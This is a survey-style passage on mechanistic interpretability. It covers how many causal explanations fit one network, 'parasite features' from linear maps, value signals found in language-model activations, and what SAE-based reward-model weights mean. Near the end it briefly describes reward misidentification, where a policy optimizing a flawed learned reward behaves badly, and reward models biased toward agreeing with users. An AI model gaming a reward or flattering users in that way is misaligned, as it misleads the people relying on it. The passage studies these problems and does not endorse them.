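Several explanations can fit the same network even without elaborate maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exactly one of these two inputs is true". The network was small enough to search exhaustively. They matched the variables of two candidate algorithms to groups of neurons, without rotating anything, and found 159 matches that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm.

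They also worked in the other order, looking first for circuits (parts of the network that give the right answers on their own) and then for logical operations that the neurons in each circuit could be performing. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 with the first method and from 38 to 910,000 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the numbers, but the reduction levelled off after four operations. This gives some hope for large models, which have to use the same neurons for many things. But size and harder data don't remove the problem by themselves. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small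 layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as different if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and many of those explanations may be nearly the same. More seriously, two different algorithms passed every swap in one network.

### The case for linear maps

Allowing only linear maps rules out the lookup table in the proof and gives results that depend on what the network has learned. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map was almost perfect both before training and throughout it. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. A linear map was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance on the task.

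So as the network learns, the map does less of the computation. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as support for linear features, but admit that they can't formalize this intuition. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task.

One reason to expect linear features is that the next layer usually begins by taking weighted sums, so it can immediately use any variable that a single weighted sum recovers. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adds a reason based on prediction. A network is more likely to apply the same algorithm to new inputs if the algorithm's variables have a form that the network uses, and is unlikely to do so if the form is contrived.

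Neither reason is decisive, because a network with several more layers can also decode a variable stored nonlinearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction encodes which symbol it is, and the vector's length encodes the symbol's position in the sequence. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable stored nonlinearly in pretrained large language models, but researchers have mostly looked with linear tools.

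Linearity doesn't determine the choice of coordinates either. Suppose the robot's value is 3d + b. We can copy the number of deliveries d from another shift while holding either the charge b or the total t fixed. The value changes as predicted in both cases, and both maps are linear. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where in a network each variable is represented.

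### Parasite features

A linear map can even connect two things that are unconnected in the network. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra neuron, g, that is −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect anything. A separate direction, n, determines the verb. The model writes "is" when n is below zero and "are" when n is above zero.

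Suppose n is −1 for both "the man" and "the woman", and an observer describes the activations by g and m = n − 3g. For "the man", g is −1, so m is −1 + 3 = 2. The observer then copies g = 1 from "the woman" while holding m at 2. This raises n to 5, and the model writes "are". The verb changes only because the observer held m fixed instead of n, but it looks as if the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural.

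Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can produce a parasite feature whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough.

They then found such features in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear mixing of just two coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, they could make the subject's gender control the verb. That mechanism is implausible, but their second case had appeared in a benchmark as a plausible one. When Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, it might use a variable for carrying the one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone couldn't reliably produce this effect, but rotations followed by the two-coordinate mixing could.

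To test whether the model depends on this variable, the researchers removed both dimensions that the map had found. Accuracy on ordinary additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. An experimenter can control the answer through the two dimensions, but the model hardly seems to depend on them for adding. The researchers caution that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't depend on them.

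### Held-out tests and simplicity

If linearity is hard to justify, we could allow any map and require it to work on new data. This catches some bad maps. The nonlinear map failed when Sutter and colleagues tested the task with Juana and Kristi on names that hadn't appeared in training. But a held-out test with familiar names had not ruled out the maps for random networks, so the new inputs have to differ from the training data in a relevant way.

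Geiger, Harding and Icard think an explanation is good because it allows this kind of prediction. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs, one of shapes and one of faces, either both match or both differ. If the child first checks whether each pair matches, the same method should work when we replace the faces with arrows. Geiger and his colleagues cite work by Huang and co-workers in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

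A held-out test is less useful against parasite features, because directions for gender and for plural verbs can exist in new sentences too. The effects in *Parasite Features* also appeared on held-out data. The test can't distinguish between the robot's two descriptions either, since both predict every new shift correctly.

Another option is to penalise complicated maps. This requires deciding how much extra accuracy justifies an extra layer, and nobody has a principled answer. Researchers had the same argument about probes, the small models that predict a quantity from activations, and never settled it. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can single out one explanation, and question whether we should reject a rival because it involves one more node.

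A more modest precaution is to try the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the eight-layer map does about equally well before and after training, so its success isn't evidence of what the model learned. The linear map does much better after training, and learning has to explain that difference, even though the difference doesn't identify one set of coordinates.

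### Which claims the experiments support

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about activations by the evidence they require. For the robot, the three levels would be:

- **Association.** If a probe predicts the charge from the activations, the charge is readable there. The robot may still ignore it.
- **Intervention.** If copying the charge from another shift changes the robot's choices, that edit has an effect, on average, in the situations tested.
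- **Counterfactual.** To claim that the robot would have recharged last Tuesday if it had represented its battery as lower, one must also specify what else would have stayed the same.

A successful swap shows that an edit is sufficient to change behaviour. It doesn't rule out other explanations or show that the network needs the edited part, since another part might do the same job. Similarly, researchers can steer a model to be more polite, for example, by adding a vector to its activations, but the vector may mix several concepts and need not correspond to a variable that the model normally uses.

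In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary and don't conclude that the findings are wrong.

Some researchers would reply that control is enough. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the alignment map is contrived, because an experimenter can still use the map to produce each predicted effect. They add that such an implementation may explain very little. Joshi and colleagues object that edits that work in one setting often fail in others, as when an edit to a model's stored facts stops working once someone rephrases the question.

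How much identifiability we need also depends on the purpose. According to Joshi and colleagues, sorting inputs into two classes requires knowing the activations only up to an invertible linear map and a shift. Steering may need only the subspace that contains a group of related concepts, while editing one piece of knowledge needs individual coordinates. A table that lists a separate value for each feature also needs individual coordinates, as well as a scale for each feature, because doubling a feature's unit doubles its weight.

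## What do value signals found inside language models show?

The delivery robot's network outputs a value, so an observer knows that its features contribute to that value. An ordinary language model outputs only probabilities for the next token, but researchers have found signals in its activations that resemble utilities or value estimates. Some read the signal from a whole layer, some find a direction and steer along it, and some identify a few coordinates. How much of each finding still holds after a change of coordinates depends on the method used.

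### Predicting stated preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They drew each pair from a list of 500 outcomes and presented it in both orders, because a model without a clear preference often picks the same letter regardless of which outcome that letter labels.

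They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their statistical model, an outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. The probability that the language model chooses x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one. If the means are 1 apart and both spreads are 1, for example, the probability is 76%. Adding the same number to every mean changes none of these probabilities, and neither does multiplying all means and spreads by the same positive number. So a utility of zero has no special meaning, and a positive utility doesn't show that the model considers the outcome good.

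The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better for larger models. For the largest models, the chance of an inconsistent cycle (choosing x over y, y over z, and z over x) was below 1%.

To look for utilities inside the models, Mazeika and colleagues gave each model one outcome at a time and trained a linear probe to predict the outcome's μ and σ from the activations. When the probe used each model's best layer, its accuracy rose with model size and, in the largest models, came close to that of utilities fitted to each outcome separately.

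This finding holds under any invertible linear change of coordinates, because the probe's weights can be adjusted to compensate. But the weights on individual coordinates depend on the coordinates chosen, so we can't use them to find out which parts of the activations the preferences depend on.

The rise with model size has at least two possible explanations besides a clearer internal utility. Smaller models choose less consistently, which limits how well any utility function can predict their choices, including one read from activations. Larger models also represent the meaning of a text in more detail, so a probe might learn from the amounts alone that $500,000 is better than $10, even if the model never computes a utility. The probe shows that this information can be read from the activations. Mazeika and colleagues did not test whether editing the activations changes the choices, so the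 result does not show that the model uses the information to choose.

### A direction for being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a different signal in the language model Qwen3-8B, the model's estimate of whether its current approach will succeed. They derived it from 300 conversations about a guessing game. The player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Once the player discovers the rule, it satisfies the rule on the first attempt from then on. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the conversations, so the researchers could choose when the player discovers the rule.

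They constructed the axis in four steps:

1. Take the first paragraph that the player writes after the round in which it discovers the rule.
2. Split it at the token that satisfies the rule. In "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", this is the dash.
3. Average Qwen's activations over the tokens after the split, and subtract the average over the tokens before it.
4. Average this difference over all the conversations.

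The result is a vector v for each layer, and most of the experiments use layer 21. The researchers measure the value of a text by taking the cosine similarity between v and each token's activations, then averaging over the tokens.

On 25 new rules, this measure separated the tokens after the split from those before it with an AUC above 0.95. The AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. However, the tokens after the split come later in the paragraph in both the old and new examples, so a direction that partly encodes position could also pass this test.

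The results on other tasks are harder to explain by position. The researchers let Qwen solve 455 competition mathematics problems and asked it whether its answer was correct. The measure just before its reply separated confident cases from unconfident ones with an AUC above 0.75. The measure also fell sharply just before Qwen abandoned an approach with a phrase such as "Wait". In 225 programming problems, the measure was usually higher for correct code than for the same code with its lines shuffled, by about one standard deviation. The difference was smaller when the code contained a bug or a syntax error.

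Jiang and colleagues also steered the model by adding multiples of v to its activations. With a positive multiple, Qwen more often predicted that a partial solution would turn out correct. It also backtracked less and wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. A negative multiple had the opposite effects. When they asked whether the solution was incorrect, steering changed the share of "yes" answers in the other direction, so v doesn't simply make "yes" more likely.

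A linear change of coordinates does not change the effect of steering, because v is a difference between two average activations and transforms in the same way as they do. A rotation preserves the cosine between v and an activation vector, but stretching some directions more than others can change it.

### Probes and steering vectors

A probe assigns a number to each activation vector, while a steering vector is a displacement from one activation vector to another. Both are lists with one number per coordinate, and researchers often train a probe and then add it to the activations as if it were a displacement.

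The two observers start with the same probe for the robot's value but make different edits when they add it to the state. In terms of deliveries d and charge b, the probe is (3, 1), so adding it raises deliveries by three and charge by one, which raises the value by 10. In terms of d and the total t = d + b, the same probe is (2, 1), so adding it raises deliveries by two and the total by one. The charge therefore falls by one, and the value rises by only 5.

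We need an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, to convert probes into displacements consistently. We can write it as a matrix G, which turns a displacement v into the probe Gv and a probe w into the displacement G⁻¹w. Using the same list of numbers for a probe and its displacement means choosing the identity matrix for G. Each robot observer made that choice in their own coordinates, so they measured lengths and angles differently.

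In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that adding a probe to activations is a type mismatch, and that doing so is valid only if the geometry is Euclidean. They propose taking the geometry from the model's outputs instead. Let λ be the final representation, from which the model computes its token probabilities, and let β be a probe for some concept. We want to set the probe's score βᵀλ to a chosen number while changing the probabilities as little as possible.

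1. Measure the change in the probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the original representation is λ₀, the divergence is A(λ) − A(λ₀) − φ(λ₀)ᵀ(λ − λ₀). Here A(λ) is the term that makes the probabilities add up to one, and φ(λ) is its gradient. This gradient equals the average of the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities.
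2. Differentiate with respect to λ, which gives φ(λ) − φ(λ₀).
3. At the smallest divergence for a given score, this gradient must be a multiple of β. So φ(λ) = φ(λ₀) + tβ for some number t.

So the probe should be added to the average token vector φ, not to the representation λ. For a small step, this amounts to using the covariance matrix of the token vectors, again weighted by the tokens' probabilities, as G. This matrix varies from text to text, so no single G is right for the whole layer.

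Park and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-3-4B by changing verbs to the third person. In one example, where the sentence could continue with "maintain" or "operate", adding the probe directly to the representation gave considerable probability to the unrelated word "to" before the model reached the intended form. Their method instead moved probability straight from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". But the method applies to representations that feed directly into token probabilities or something similar, so it doesn't provide an inner product for the middle layers.

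The value axis v is already a displacement, so Jiang and colleagues could steer with it without choosing an inner product. But to measure the value of a text, they had to turn v into a probe. They did this with the cosine, which takes the identity matrix as the inner product. This choice has some justification, because in a transformer with RMSNorm, such as Qwen3-8B, the weights can absorb only rotations of the residual stream, and rotations don't change cosines. However, this doesn't show that the later layers read value by comparing activations with v.

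Another common choice for G is the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, which gives less weight to directions that vary a lot for other reasons. Suppose success raises two coordinates by 1 each, and the coordinates otherwise vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 3. With the probe (1, 1), success raises the reading by 0.63 standard deviations. Dividing each entry by its coordinate's variance gives the probe (1, 1/9), which increases this to 1.05. The two probes can rank texts differently, although both come from the same displacement. The second probe gives the same readings in any linear coordinates, as long as we recompute the covariance in them.

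Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that there are many reasonable ways to construct a value axis, and that theirs may contain features specific to the guessing game. They ran most of their experiments on one model.

### Value neurons

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) make a claim about individual coordinates of the residual stream. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from one layer's residual stream whether a language model would answer a problem correctly, and tested it on the activations just before the model begins its answer. They then ranked the coordinates by the total size of the weights connecting each one to the probe's first hidden layer, and removed the lowest-ranked ones.

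In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the AUC hardly fell when less than 1% of the coordinates remained. Xu and colleagues call the remaining coordinates "value neurons", but they are coordinates of the residual stream, and little in the architecture distinguishes them from other directions.

The predictions were only moderately accurate. Across four other models and two sets of problems, the value neurons had an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for a linear probe on the full activations and 0.62 for question length alone. For the smallest model, question length did better than the value neurons on both sets. When the probe instead used activations from the end of the model's answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

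The researchers set 1% of the coordinates in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to zero and measured the model's accuracy on the mathematics test MATH500. Accuracy was 75.2% without any edit. The last column shows the result for coordinates chosen with Wanda, an existing method for finding important parts of a network.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random coordinates | Coordinates from a next-token probe | Wanda |
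|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

So these coordinates affect the model far more than randomly chosen ones do. To test whether they matter specifically for reasoning, the researchers zeroed the value neurons in layer 2 and tested the model on other tasks. Accuracy fell by 40.2 percentage points on grade-school mathematics and by 16.0 points on science questions. On two tests of factual recall, it rose by 3.6 points on one and fell by 3.0 points on the other.

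This pattern fits a signal related to reward, but damage unrelated to reward could also hurt mathematics more than factual recall. A mathematical solution can run to hundreds of tokens, and small errors can build up along the way, while a factual answer is usually short.

Xu and colleagues describe their interventions as preliminary and name two possible confounds. A probe trained on a different sample of the model's answers might select different coordinates, and the value neurons may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations.

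Large activations matter because RMSNorm divides the whole vector by its length. For example, the activations (30, 4, 3) have a length of about 30.4. Setting the first coordinate to zero reduces the length to 5, so the other two are about six times as large after normalization as they would otherwise be. Zeroing one large coordinate can therefore disrupt the next layer's entire input, whatever that coordinate represents. A random 1% of coordinates will usually not include such large ones.

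The researchers partly addressed this by zeroing coordinates that earlier methods associate with extreme activations. In layer 2, zeroing the coordinates chosen by the most harmful of these methods lowered accuracy on MATH500 to 65.8%, while zeroing the value neurons lowered it to 37.0%. This makes large activations a less likely explanation, though the researchers don't consider the question settled.

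### "Sparse" is a claim about axes

Rotating the axes can concentrate the weights of a linear score on one coordinate or spread them over hundreds, so anyone who calls a signal sparse has to specify the axes.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) notes that rotating an autoencoder's features does not change its reconstructions. A probe that uses all the features also predicts just as well after the rotation, but a probe limited to one or two features may do worse.

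Xu and colleagues argue that sparsity is possible because a single number, the estimated chance of a correct answer, captures all the information the activations contain about success. This argument shows that a useful one-dimensional summary exists, but because it holds in every basis, it doesn't show that the summary lies along a few of the network's own coordinates.

To test for that, one could repeat the experiment in rotated axes:

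1. Draw a random rotation R and replace every activation vector h by Rh.
2. Train a new probe on the rotated activations, with the same data and settings.
3. Remove coordinates in the same way, and compare the AUC when 1% remain.
4. Set the top 1% of rotated coordinates to zero, rotate back, and let the model continue.
5. Repeat this with many rotations.

If the native axes do much better than the rotated ones, the signal is sparse in the network's own coordinates. If both do equally well, the result describes the activations as a whole, and "value neurons" is a misleading name. In the fourth step, it would also help to compare edits that remove the same share of the vector's squared length, so that the result doesn't depend mainly on which edit removes larger coordinates.

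The result of such a test is hard to guess. If the activations vary equally in all directions and a linear probe predicts success, then after a random rotation the 1% of coordinates with the largest weights would hold about 8% of the squared weight. A probe restricted to those coordinates would have a correlation of only 0.29 with the full probe. In that case, a result like that of Xu and colleagues would be strong evidence for the native axes.

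If the activations instead varied mostly along 20 directions, almost any 1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's 3,584 coordinates (about 36) would contain nearly all the information, whether or not we had rotated them first. Real activations are somewhere between these extremes, and de Varda and colleagues found that the native axes have only a small advantage for other kinds of features.

Xu and colleagues did not run this control. None of the eight alternatives they compared with the value neurons, including those in the table, used a rotated basis. The control is practical, and researchers have used it for related questions. For example, *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tests whether the effects of features on a model's behaviour add up, and compares the learned features with eight random rotations of the same subspace for each prompt.

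Xu and colleagues report that the value neurons are in similar positions in related models. They compared a base model with two versions of it fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. Each pair of models shared 38% to 45% of its value neurons, as calculated from their overlap scores, when chance would give about 1%. This suggests that the three models carry the signal in similar directions, but it doesn't show that the native axes are special. If two probes rely on nearly the same direction, its largest entries will be in the same places in any basis that the models share. Separately pretrained models would be a different case, because McCann found that their residual streams differ by what looks like a random rotation.

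The same gap appears in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied points in a mathematical solution where a model could plausibly continue with any of several tokens. For each option, they sampled 128 continuations and counted how many reached the right answer. The best and worst options at a given point differed by 7.3 percentage points on average. Linear probes could predict which option was better, sometimes from only a few coordinates of a layer's output, and some coordinates recurred across probes trained on different parts of the data. As controls they used activation size, token identity and token probability, but these don't test whether a rotated basis would work as well.

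Part of the zeroing result still holds if we rotate the axes. The value neurons in a layer span a subspace with about 36 dimensions, and setting them to zero removes the part of the activations in that subspace. The same edit described in rotated axes lowers accuracy just as much, so the model depends on something in this subspace. But without the control, we can't conclude that the subspace's coordinates are separate units that each represent value.

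### Expected success and stated preference

Even if the rotated-basis test favoured the value neurons and everyone agreed on the inner product for the value axis, we would still need to know what the signals measure. The value neurons measure the chance of answering correctly, and the value axis appears to measure confidence in the current approach. Both depend on a task that someone else has set. In the guessing game, the measure rises once Qwen's text includes a dash, but only because the rule requires one, so the rise isn't evidence that Qwen values dashes.

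Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, explicitly use such a signal as a forecast. They train a linear probe on a model's activations and measures of its uncertainty about each token to predict the average score an automatic checker will give its answers. The probe often did as well as a separate network of the model's size trained for the same task. During reinforcement learning, they subtract the forecast from the actual score, so the model learns from how much better or worse it did than expected. If the checker rewarded wrong answers, the same procedure would produce a probe that forecasts high scores when the model is likely to answer wrongly.

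Jiang and colleagues tested directly whether the value axis reflects preferences. They trained 50 versions of Qwen to choose a particular item, such as a grapefruit, from a list. After training, the models chose it 88% of the time, up from 27%. But when the researchers put each item into the model's answer and measured its value on the axis, the preferred item scored highest in only 36.2% of trials, up from 21%, so guessing a model's preference from the axis would usually be wrong.

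The word's position also mattered. In ten of these models, training raised how often the preferred item came first from 24.1% to 35.9% when the word was in the model's own answer, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% when it was in the user's list. The researchers conclude that the axis tracks the model's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable an option is.

Jiang and colleagues also built a second axis from the same conversations by comparing whole paragraphs before and after the first positive feedback. When they added this second axis to an item in the user's list, the untrained model chose that item 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%. Adding the value axis did not raise the rate. They think the second axis may represent how likely something is to earn the user's approval. That is closer to a preference, but approval may matter only as a sign of success.

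A low reading on the value axis is therefore weak evidence of dislike. Among 57,432 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, some of the lowest readings came from questions about whether Taiwan is part of China. A request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake* was also near the bottom, and an aversion to politics would not explain both. The highest readings came from narrow requests with a fixed format, such as extracting a number from a text. The model's confidence explains all of these readings better than its liking for the prompts does.

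The utilities in *Utility Engineering* come from forced choices between outcomes, so they are closer to what people usually mean by values. They also predict some behaviour outside those choices. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

But a model can prefer one outcome because it leads to another. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two endings. Suppose working hard leads to a promotion 70% of the time, and not working hard does so 20% of the time. If a promotion is worth 10 and no promotion is worth 0, working hard is worth 7 on average and not working hard is worth 2. A model that values only promotions will prefer working hard, just like a model that values hard work for its own sake.

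In larger models, the utilities of the starting situations were closer to the values calculated this way from the endings. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. This suggests that the models' stated preferences partly reflect what outcomes lead to. It doesn't show that the models ultimately value the endings, because a promotion may matter only for the salary that comes with it, and the scenario ends before the salary is paid.

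## What do the feature weights of a reward model mean?

A reward model's output is a score, so an observer doesn't have to search the model for a value signal. Some researchers have built reward models whose score is a weighted sum of named features. The weights seem to show directly what such a model values.

### How SARM computes a score

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model of this kind, called SARM, from Llama 3 language models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They proceeded in four steps:

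1. Train a TopK SAE on activations from the language model's middle layer. They used only the last token of each sentence, so that the features would capture the meaning of whole sentences.
2. Remove the layers above the middle one, discard the SAE's decoder, and attach a linear readout to the encoder. The score of a response is r = w₁z₁ + … + w_M z_M, where the z's are the feature activations at its last token. For the larger model, M is 65,536, and at most 192 features are active at a time.
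3. Train the readout and the remaining layers of the language model on about 80,000 pairs of responses, one of them marked as preferred. The SAE encoder stays fixed.
4. Collect texts that activate each feature, and have the language model GPT-4o describe what they have in common.

The table shows some of the features and their weights, multiplied by 10,000.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.01 |
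| General advice | +7.63 |
| Ethical considerations | +7.06 |
| Numerical calculations and problem-solving | +3.51 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 |

The model is also accurate. On RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better response, the version built from the larger language model scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary reward model of similar origin and 72.3 for GPT-4.1.

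To test whether they could adjust the model's preferences, Zhang and colleagues found the feature most strongly associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. The scores of good responses to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all other scores hardly changed.

### Three claims about the weights

A list like this invites three different claims:

- The score is a sum of separate contributions from these features.
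- No other set of features would do equally well.
- Each weight says how much the model cares about whatever the feature's name describes.

SARM's design guarantees that the score is such a sum. It also guarantees part of the editing experiment's result, because multiplying wᵢ by a number c changes the score by (c − 1)wᵢzᵢ, whatever the feature means. The experiment adds the finding that the chosen feature is active mainly on good responses to safety prompts.

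The score is additive in the feature activations, but not necessarily in the properties of the text. Suppose three features have activations of 5, 4 and 3 before the SAE keeps the two largest and sets the other to 0. If a rewrite of the response raises the third to 4.5, the SAE keeps the third instead of the second. The third feature's activation then goes from 0 to 4.5, the second's goes from 4 to 0, and the score changes by 4.5w₃ − 4w₂. The weight w₃ is the change in score per unit increase in the third feature with the others held fixed, but this rewrite also changes the second.

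Some reward models that use SAE features are not additive in them. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects 128 features that are active more often on preferred responses and 128 that are active more often on rejected ones. It measures how far a representation points along each feature's direction, then feeds the 256 numbers into a small neural network. With only 1,000 labelled examples, this method was more accurate on a truthfulness test than the four reward models in the comparison. But the effect of one feature can depend on the others, so no single weight describes that effect.

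### Would other features do as well?

In an ordinary reward model with a linear readout, any way of writing the last representation as a sum also writes the reward as a sum, as *IR³* (2026) points out. Finding an additive description of the reward is therefore trivial. SAEs trained from different seeds give different sums. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives another by describing preferences with weights on principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them.

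SARM's features are better candidates for the network's own axes, because the network computes its score from them. The TopK step compares the features one by one, so changing the other weights can't compensate for a rotation that mixes them. But researchers chose these axes when they built an SAE into the network, and a different SAE would have produced a different network with different axes.

Such a network might be just as accurate. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of features in the smaller model from 8 to 32 times the width of the language model, and the RewardBench 2 score stayed between 62.5 and 63.9. Changing how many features could be active made little difference either. They compared only the models' accuracy, so we don't know whether features with similar names received similar weights.

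Replacing the larger model's SAE encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size lowered the score from 73.6 to 68.4. This shows that the SAE's features are better than an arbitrary starting point, but not that they are the only good ones.

### Correlated features and unstable weights

Even if everyone agreed on the features, the preference data might not determine their weights. Suppose a reward model scores responses by accuracy and level of detail, and the accurate responses in the data are nearly always the detailed ones. The table compares two sets of weights.

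| Accuracy | Detail | 2 × accuracy + 2 × detail | 5 × accuracy − detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 2.0 | 1.9 | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| 3.0 | 3.1 | 12.2 | 11.9 |
| 4.0 | 3.9 | 15.8 | 16.1 |

The two models rank the responses in the same order, and their scores never differ by more than 0.3, but detail has a weight of 2 in the first model and −1 in the second. The scores are close because they differ by three times the gap between accuracy and detail, which is always small in these data. For a detailed but inaccurate response, with an accuracy of 1 and a detail of 4, the first model gives a score of 10 and the second gives 1.

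The disagreement matters once someone trains a language model to maximize the score, which can lead to unusual combinations of features. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses the term reward misidentification for a learned reward that has a low test error but leads to bad behaviour when an agent optimizes it.

Statisticians know the same problem from additive models in general. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) gives an example with seven variables, three of which directly determine the outcome. One of the three is almost exactly the square of a fourth variable. A model that used the fourth variable in its place had a typical error of 0.539, against 0.528 with the right three, and each figure varied by about 0.01 between training runs. A method that keeps only one of two identical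 features has to choose between them arbitrarily.

One proposed remedy is to penalize correlation between the terms of the sum. Zhang, Martinelli and John show that the terms can become uncorrelated and still depend on each other nonlinearly, so the contribution of each feature stays unclear. They think it is better to show experts several models that fit the data well than just one.

SARM's features appear to overlap in this way. Its examples for "calculations and programming" and for "general advice" both include the same sentence, about making code modular and reusable. Two features in the table concern calculations, with weights of 8.01 and 3.51. If both are usually active on the same responses, neither weight alone measures how much the model rewards correct mathematics. To compare the weights, we also need to know how strongly each feature is usually active.

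Some weights may also be undetermined because preference data can identify only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves every comparison unchanged. If a "calculations" feature is equally active on both responses to every mathematics question, its contribution cancels when the model compares them, so a positive weight on it would not indicate which answers the model prefers.

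Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume that every combination of factors can occur in the data, so that the effects of the factors can be separated. If two factors always occur together, no amount of data can separate their effects, and if they are strongly correlated, separating them takes a lot of data. For example, questions about work usually get formal answers, so it takes a large dataset to include enough informal answers for comparison.

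### An attempt to prove which factors matter

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to recover the factors that should determine the reward, then train a reward model on them. They assume that an invertible function turns latent factors into the text of a prompt and response. They also assume that the observer knows a variable S that stands in for an unwanted influence, such as the length of the response, like the auxiliary variables in the theorems on nonlinear ICA. Some of the latent factors, Z_S, depend on S, and the others, Z_C, are independent of it.

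The main assumption is that the probability of any event that can't be described by Z_C alone differs between at least two values of S. By the theorem, a model of this form that matches the distribution of the data then recovers Z_C up to an invertible transformation. The proof is by contradiction. If the learned version of Z_C also depended on Z_S, the probability of some event defined by it would change with S, but the model makes the learned version independent of S.

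If S has only two values, the assumption never holds for continuous factors, although Ng and colleagues say that two values can be enough. Since Z_S depends on S, some combinations of factors become more likely when S changes and others become less likely. We can choose a small region of each kind so that the two changes in probability cancel. Together, the regions form an event that depends on Z_S but has the same probability for both values of S.

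The conclusion can also fail, no matter how many values S has. Suppose Z_C consists of two independent Gaussian factors with equal variance, and Z_S is the length of the response, which is independent of both. Suppose we then rotate the two Gaussians by an angle that depends on the length. The rotated factors are still a pair of independent Gaussians at every length, so they are independent of S and fit the data equally well. But if we change only the length of a response, the rotated factors change, and so can a reward computed from them.

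Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't provide weights. An invertible transformation can mix all the factors in Z_C, so the theorem separates the wanted factors from the unwanted ones only as a group. This is enough to remove a bias, which is Ng and colleagues' goal, but not to list what each factor contributes.

A second theorem relies on differences between the people who judge the responses instead of on S. It assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of some of the factors, and that the weights vary enough from person to person. The factors that everyone uses are then recoverable as a group. These are the right factors only if everyone uses all of the right factors and no unwanted factor influences everyone. For example, if all the judges favor long answers, the recovered group will include length.

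The experiments test only the method that uses S. On artificial data, the true and learned versions of Z_C predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. In another experiment, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to responses so that agreeing with the user usually accompanied being correct, then weakened or reversed this link in the test data. They also trained models on shoe reviews where positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The table shows each model's lowest accuracy across the test sets.

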